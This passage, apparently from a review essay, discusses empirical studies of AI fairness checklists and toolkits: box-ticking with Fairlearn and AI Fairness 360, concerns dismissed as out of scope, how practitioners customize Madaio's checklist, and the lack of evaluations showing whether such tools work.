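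The low priority that practitioners reported in 2020 was therefore still common five years later, including among people with no special interest in the subject. But Boufaied and colleagues also found evidence that incentives were not the only problem. When they asked what made fairness difficult to identify and apply, 12 participants named problems with data and only one named lack of time. Eleven used no technique to promote fairness, and some confused fairness with accuracy. Teams like these lack knowledge and methods as well as a reason to use them. The claim that tools matter less than authority fits large companies better, because they may already have toolkits and specialists whose advice product teams can ignore.

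The researchers found no meaningful differences by role, seniority or region, and concluded that the weakness of fairness practice is industry-wide. A sample of 26 people is too small to show that. The participants came from so many countries and roles that most groups contained only a few people, so even large differences between groups could go unnoticed. The sample also provides little evidence about large companies with ethics boards.

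For *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 machine learning practitioners about how they recognize and handle assumptions, such as the assumption that a dataset represents the people a system will serve. Most said their normal workflow gave them few chances to reflect on assumptions. They tended to look for a faulty one when the data looked suspiciously tidy, a model did surprisingly well, or the results had unexpected consequences for the business. They could easily overlook a model that served one group badly but produced ordinary-looking results.

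The researchers also asked participants to comment on passages from the documentation of three large language models, PaLM 2, BLOOM and Llama 2. One data scientist said they went straight to the technical documentation, datasets and benchmarks when using such models, and treated the safety reports as "terms and conditions". Teams that build on another company's model often depend on its documentation to learn its weaknesses, so this habit could leave them unaware of harms the developer has already described.

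Some participants worked at organizations with compulsory risk questionnaires, which have the official standing that the data scientist in Deng and colleagues' study had to borrow. Mothilal and colleagues found that the checklist format and numerical ratings of such tools could hide the consequences of the assumptions behind people's answers. A designer who worked with state organizations described a questionnaire so broad that nearly every project showed some risk, after which the team wrote a plan for controlling it. Users complained that they could propose a horrific system and satisfy the process by promising to reduce the harm, without having to give up the project.

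## Criticism of checklists and the replies, 2023–2026

Critics of ethics tools have long worried that teams would fill in the paperwork without changing their products, and from 2023 they began collecting evidence. Most wrote about software or toolkits in general, but one group criticized Madaio's checklist by name. Madaio co-wrote two of the most probing papers.

### Box-ticking

A fairness tool could leave a team worse off than having none, because practitioners who see acceptable numbers may stop thinking about fairness, while those without a tool at least know the work is still to be done. Testing this requires comparing people's work with and without a tool, as Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) did with 30 machine learning practitioners in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* They studied the software toolkits Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, not checklists.

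Ten participants had no practical experience with fairness. They talked through how they would build a model to predict which patients would return to a hospital within 30 days. The researchers then taught them to use one of the toolkits and gave them a similar task, predicting how heavily people would use medical services. The other 20 already knew one of the toolkits and did only the first task.

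The toolkits helped the newcomers. Before the tutorial, fairness did not naturally occur to them. Afterwards they discussed whether the model's outputs might be unfair and weighed fairness metrics against accuracy. But six of the ten ran every metric the toolkit offered without considering what each one meant, and approved the model once some metric, often chosen arbitrarily, reached a certain value. So did four of the nine participants with moderate experience and two of the eleven with the most. The researchers saw no sign that the toolkits made people more or less likely to think about other harms, such as those of using a model for the task at all.

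These groups are small, and the experienced participants may have been more critical to begin with. The newcomers had also answered an interviewer's questions about harms before they saw a toolkit, so the interview may account for some of their improvement. One participant said the interview had changed their view more than the toolkit had, because the questions pointed them in the right direction.

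That remark supports the way Madaio's team wrote the 2020 checklist, whose open-ended prompts resemble an interviewer's questions more than a toolkit's metrics. However, a form cannot press someone for a better answer as an interviewer can. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (2024), a study by Madaio, Chen and colleagues of how practitioners adapt the checklist, a product manager who had used it wanted a trained adviser to read each finished list and tell the team what it had missed. Written warnings are a poor substitute for such an adviser, since Balayn and colleagues note that practitioners do not always heed those already in Fairlearn.

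A data science manager in the 2024 study wanted ethics checklists to be a "grassroots thing", saying people would treat a compliance officer's list as busywork. But the data scientist who added fairness questions to a privacy form got teams to answer them only because the form was compulsory. A company that wants every team to use a checklist will probably have to require it, and some teams will rush through it. Open-ended prompts reduce this risk only if someone competent reads the answers.

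### Concerns that are not on the list

An official checklist may protect people who raise the problems on it, as practitioners hoped in 2020. But if the checklist makes some concerns legitimate, colleagues may find it easier to dismiss those it leaves out.

Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) develop this argument in *Power and Play*, drawing on research into environmental standards by Christensen and colleagues. Christensen's team found that such standards could legitimize a narrow range of employee criticism and tacitly rule out the rest, so they thought organizations had to create a "license to critique" deliberately.

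Companies rarely let researchers listen to their ethics discussions, so Widder and colleagues studied them indirectly. They recruited 16 people, made up of three teams from two companies and a group of activists concerned with policing and prison technology. Each group played a card game in which players combine a technology (such as autonomous food delivery) with a type of user (such as a blind user) or an event (such as a swarm of locusts) and discuss what could go wrong. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players about how the game differed from their usual discussions.

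Participants said that some concerns were treated as out of scope at work, a label that gently dismisses a concern without anyone having to argue that it is wrong. One participant described raising the climate impact of large language models with colleagues who had been told to use them and did not want to hear about it. Another said their company's internal ethics tools had narrower questions than the game, such as whether a system used protected demographic data. Power also affected which concerns people raised. During the game, one player criticized the surveillance software on company laptops, but they would not have done so in front of managers.

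The game let people speak more freely. A card reading "Random Crashes" led one man to tell his teammates that he had worked on a robot that killed its operator. The team often discussed safety, but he had never told them this before. But participants spoke freely partly because what they said had no consequences. One had noticed in earlier training sessions that people became defensive when discussion turned to their own projects. Widder and colleagues conclude that games are unlikely to change products directly, but may help employees find allies.

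They also criticize the 2020 checklist directly, arguing that the disclaimers in its introduction are not enough to keep a discussion open. They add that checklists may strengthen individual advocates, but that employees need collective power. Madaio gave feedback on a draft of their paper. The researchers did not observe anyone using the checklist, so their evidence about it is indirect.

The checklist is broader than the internal tools that participants described, since it prompts teams to question whether a system should exist. But the harms it lists all concern fairness, so it omits a model's energy use and the jobs it might eliminate. A team can add such items, but an employee whose manager has called the subject out of scope is in a weak position to propose one. The criticism that a list helps managers dismiss whatever it omits therefore still applies to the checklist, although the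 criticism that ethics tools never question the product does not.

*The Ethico-Politics of Design Toolkits* (Hollanek, 2024) makes a broader criticism, drawing on existing reviews of toolkits rather than focusing on Madaio's checklist. Hollanek argues that most toolkits oversimplify ethics so much that it cannot challenge the status quo. In Hollanek's view, ethics should not be separated from politics or become a box-ticking exercise for engineers. Hollanek finds better models in toolkits that draw on feminist theory and critical design. Madaio and his co-authors had already conceded much of Hollanek's criticism in "Seeing Like a Toolkit". Hollanek wants people to keep using toolkits but stop overselling them.

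### Fitting a general list to a particular team

A checklist general enough for every team may be too vague to act on, and a team that adapts it may do so badly. Madaio and colleagues describe a team that used a template to document one dataset, then modified it for another that seemed similar. The earlier version lacked sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the second dataset, and the team left them out again.

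The 2020 checklist came with instructions to customize it but no guidance on how to do that or who should. To learn what customizing it would involve, the researchers interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organizations for about an hour each. Three had already used the 2020 checklist, one had used Deon, and two had used checklists unrelated to ethics. Participants edited the checklist for their own projects while thinking aloud, and drew storyboards of how they had customized it or would do so. For most of them the customization was hypothetical, so the study is better evidence of what practitioners expect than of what happens on a project.

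To adapt the checklist, teams first had to decide which items applied and what was missing, such as the requirements of US health privacy law. A data scientist in health care who had used the checklist wanted clinicians, nurses and billing staff to take part. But most participants expected a product or project manager to lead the work and consult data scientists.

The list also had to fit into reviews and software that the team already used. A policy adviser wanted to add the items to existing reviews because employees were tired of new ones, and others wanted them in their project management software. But such software often closes a task once someone completes it, and a team has to return to many fairness tasks as the system changes.

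Finally, someone had to turn each item into a task with an owner and a deadline. The policy adviser loved the question about whom a system gives power to or takes power from, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" All this is articulation work, like the unpaid training and negotiating that advocates did in Deng and colleagues' study. Employers seldom recognize such work as part of responsible AI.

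The researchers' most interesting reply to the objection is that the poor fit can be useful, because team members learn about fairness and develop a shared language when they argue over what to keep. The data science manager, who had used Deon, described discussing early in a project whether a model should include race or gender. If someone questioned the decision later, the team could point to that discussion and explain that it needed the data to measure unequal effects. Some participants in Deng and colleagues' toolkit study had removed this kind of data. The evidence for the benefit is what participants said, since the researchers did not measure what any team knew before and after adapting a list.

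When adapting the list, participants were also unsure who should decide that an item was complete, or who could stop a project after a bad result. A cloud architect who advised other companies said that executives cared about fairness, middle managers wanted the best performance figures, and many young data scientists wanted to top a leaderboard. The data science manager thought the checklist was useful for people "engaging in good faith" but did not know how to get a company to do that.

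A team that can adapt a checklist can also remove its hardest items, which is a serious limit. One product manager asked whether teams could skip stages that were not relevant to them. The question is reasonable, but a team under pressure may call an item irrelevant when it is only inconvenient. Madaio and colleagues ask how far people can adapt such a resource before it stops reflecting its designers' values, and leave the question open.

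Pretrained models, including large language models, cause a different problem. One organization trains them on very large datasets, and others adapt them or build them into products. A team that starts with another company's language model did not choose the training data and may not know what it contains. Madaio and colleagues concede that it is unclear how far such a team could follow the checklist's stages. The team might have to decide which items to skip and which ones the model's developer should complete, which could make it harder to hold anyone accountable. They expect pretrained models to make articulation work far more widespread, because teams that build on a general-purpose model have to find more of the risks themselves. They suggest designing resources for this way of working but do not offer a revised checklist.

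The 2024 study supports most of the objection. It shows that a general checklist can be a useful starting point, but mainly for a team with time, varied expertise and someone who has the authority to settle disputes.

### Whether the tools work

Even a checklist that fits a team well and prompts good discussions may not make the team's product any fairer. If it doesn't, advocates are spending their limited time and influence on the wrong thing. Madaio and two co-authors raised this problem in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024).

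They distinguish usability from effectiveness. A tool is usable if its intended users find it easy to use, and effective if using it causes the desired change in a particular setting. A form for documenting datasets might be easy to complete and still fail to stop anyone misusing the data. The two aims can also conflict. Many tools are supposed to disrupt a team's habits, but evaluators often check how smoothly a tool fits into them.

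The researchers found 243 tools through earlier reviews and a database search in late 2022. They excluded those that were unavailable, too abstract or not really tools, which left 145. They chose 27 of these that varied in type, origin and stage of use, and analyzed 37 publications about them. The 2020 checklist was not among the 27, but the publications included three toolkit studies, one each by Lee and Singh, Richardson and colleagues, and Deng and colleagues.

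Most evaluations were about usability, and only four publications directly discussed effectiveness. Two of those covered only "initial effectiveness", one in a classroom and the other in pilot workshops. Evaluators typically watched one person at a time use a tool on a public dataset, although people usually build AI systems in teams. This kind of test may show that an engineer can find a disparity, but not whether the engineer's manager would allow time to fix it.

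Berman and colleagues chose tools for variety and read only public documents in English. Their counts therefore do not represent all tools, and companies may have run better evaluations without publishing them. But companies choosing tools and regulators recommending them also have to rely mostly on public information.

Kijewski, Ronchi and Vayena (2024) reach a similar conclusion from a wider literature in *The rise of checkbox AI ethics*, published in *AI and Ethics*. They asked what practical aids exist for ethical AI in health, who made them and whether anyone had validated them. From 4,284 records they selected 17 reviews, eight about health and nine about AI in general. The reviews used more than 46 terms for such aids, rarely with definitions, and only three reported who had made the aids. Few aids covered monitoring after release. The researchers conclude that much work remains to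 ensure that these aids are valid, reliable and effective.

Despite its title, the paper is a review of 17 reviews and contains no observations of people ticking boxes. It excluded reviews of a single principle, such as fairness, so it is only indirect evidence about fairness checklists. It is also not fully independent of Madaio's work, because "Seeing Like a Toolkit" is one of the reviews and a source for its finding that tools give little guidance on involving the public.

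The 2024 customization study reports no results from the pilots that Madaio's team planned in 2020 and does not measure whether any product became fairer. It calls for researchers to observe teams adapting such resources over time. Rattay did such longer-term research for a PhD thesis, following practitioners as they brought ethics toolkits into their technical work. That research examined the emotional side of the process, including moral stress, but not whether the products improved.

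Berman and colleagues propose that evaluators begin with a theory of change, a series of claims about how a tool leads to its intended result. For the checklist, the steps might be that the team discusses the items honestly, notices a harm it would otherwise have missed, persuades someone with authority to change the plan, and so ships a fairer system. The interviews give some support to the first two steps but reason to doubt the third, since participants often did not know who could stop a project.

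A company could test the whole chain by giving the checklist to randomly chosen teams and comparing their products with other teams' products. It could count the changes each team made before launch and later compare error rates across groups of users. This would be difficult because teams share advice and change their methods during a project, and the field has no agreed measures of success for many of its goals. Berman and colleagues point out that researchers in education and medicine face similar problems and still run such trials. They suggest that when a full trial is impossible, evaluators could study the conditions under which a tool seems to help, such as support from managers.
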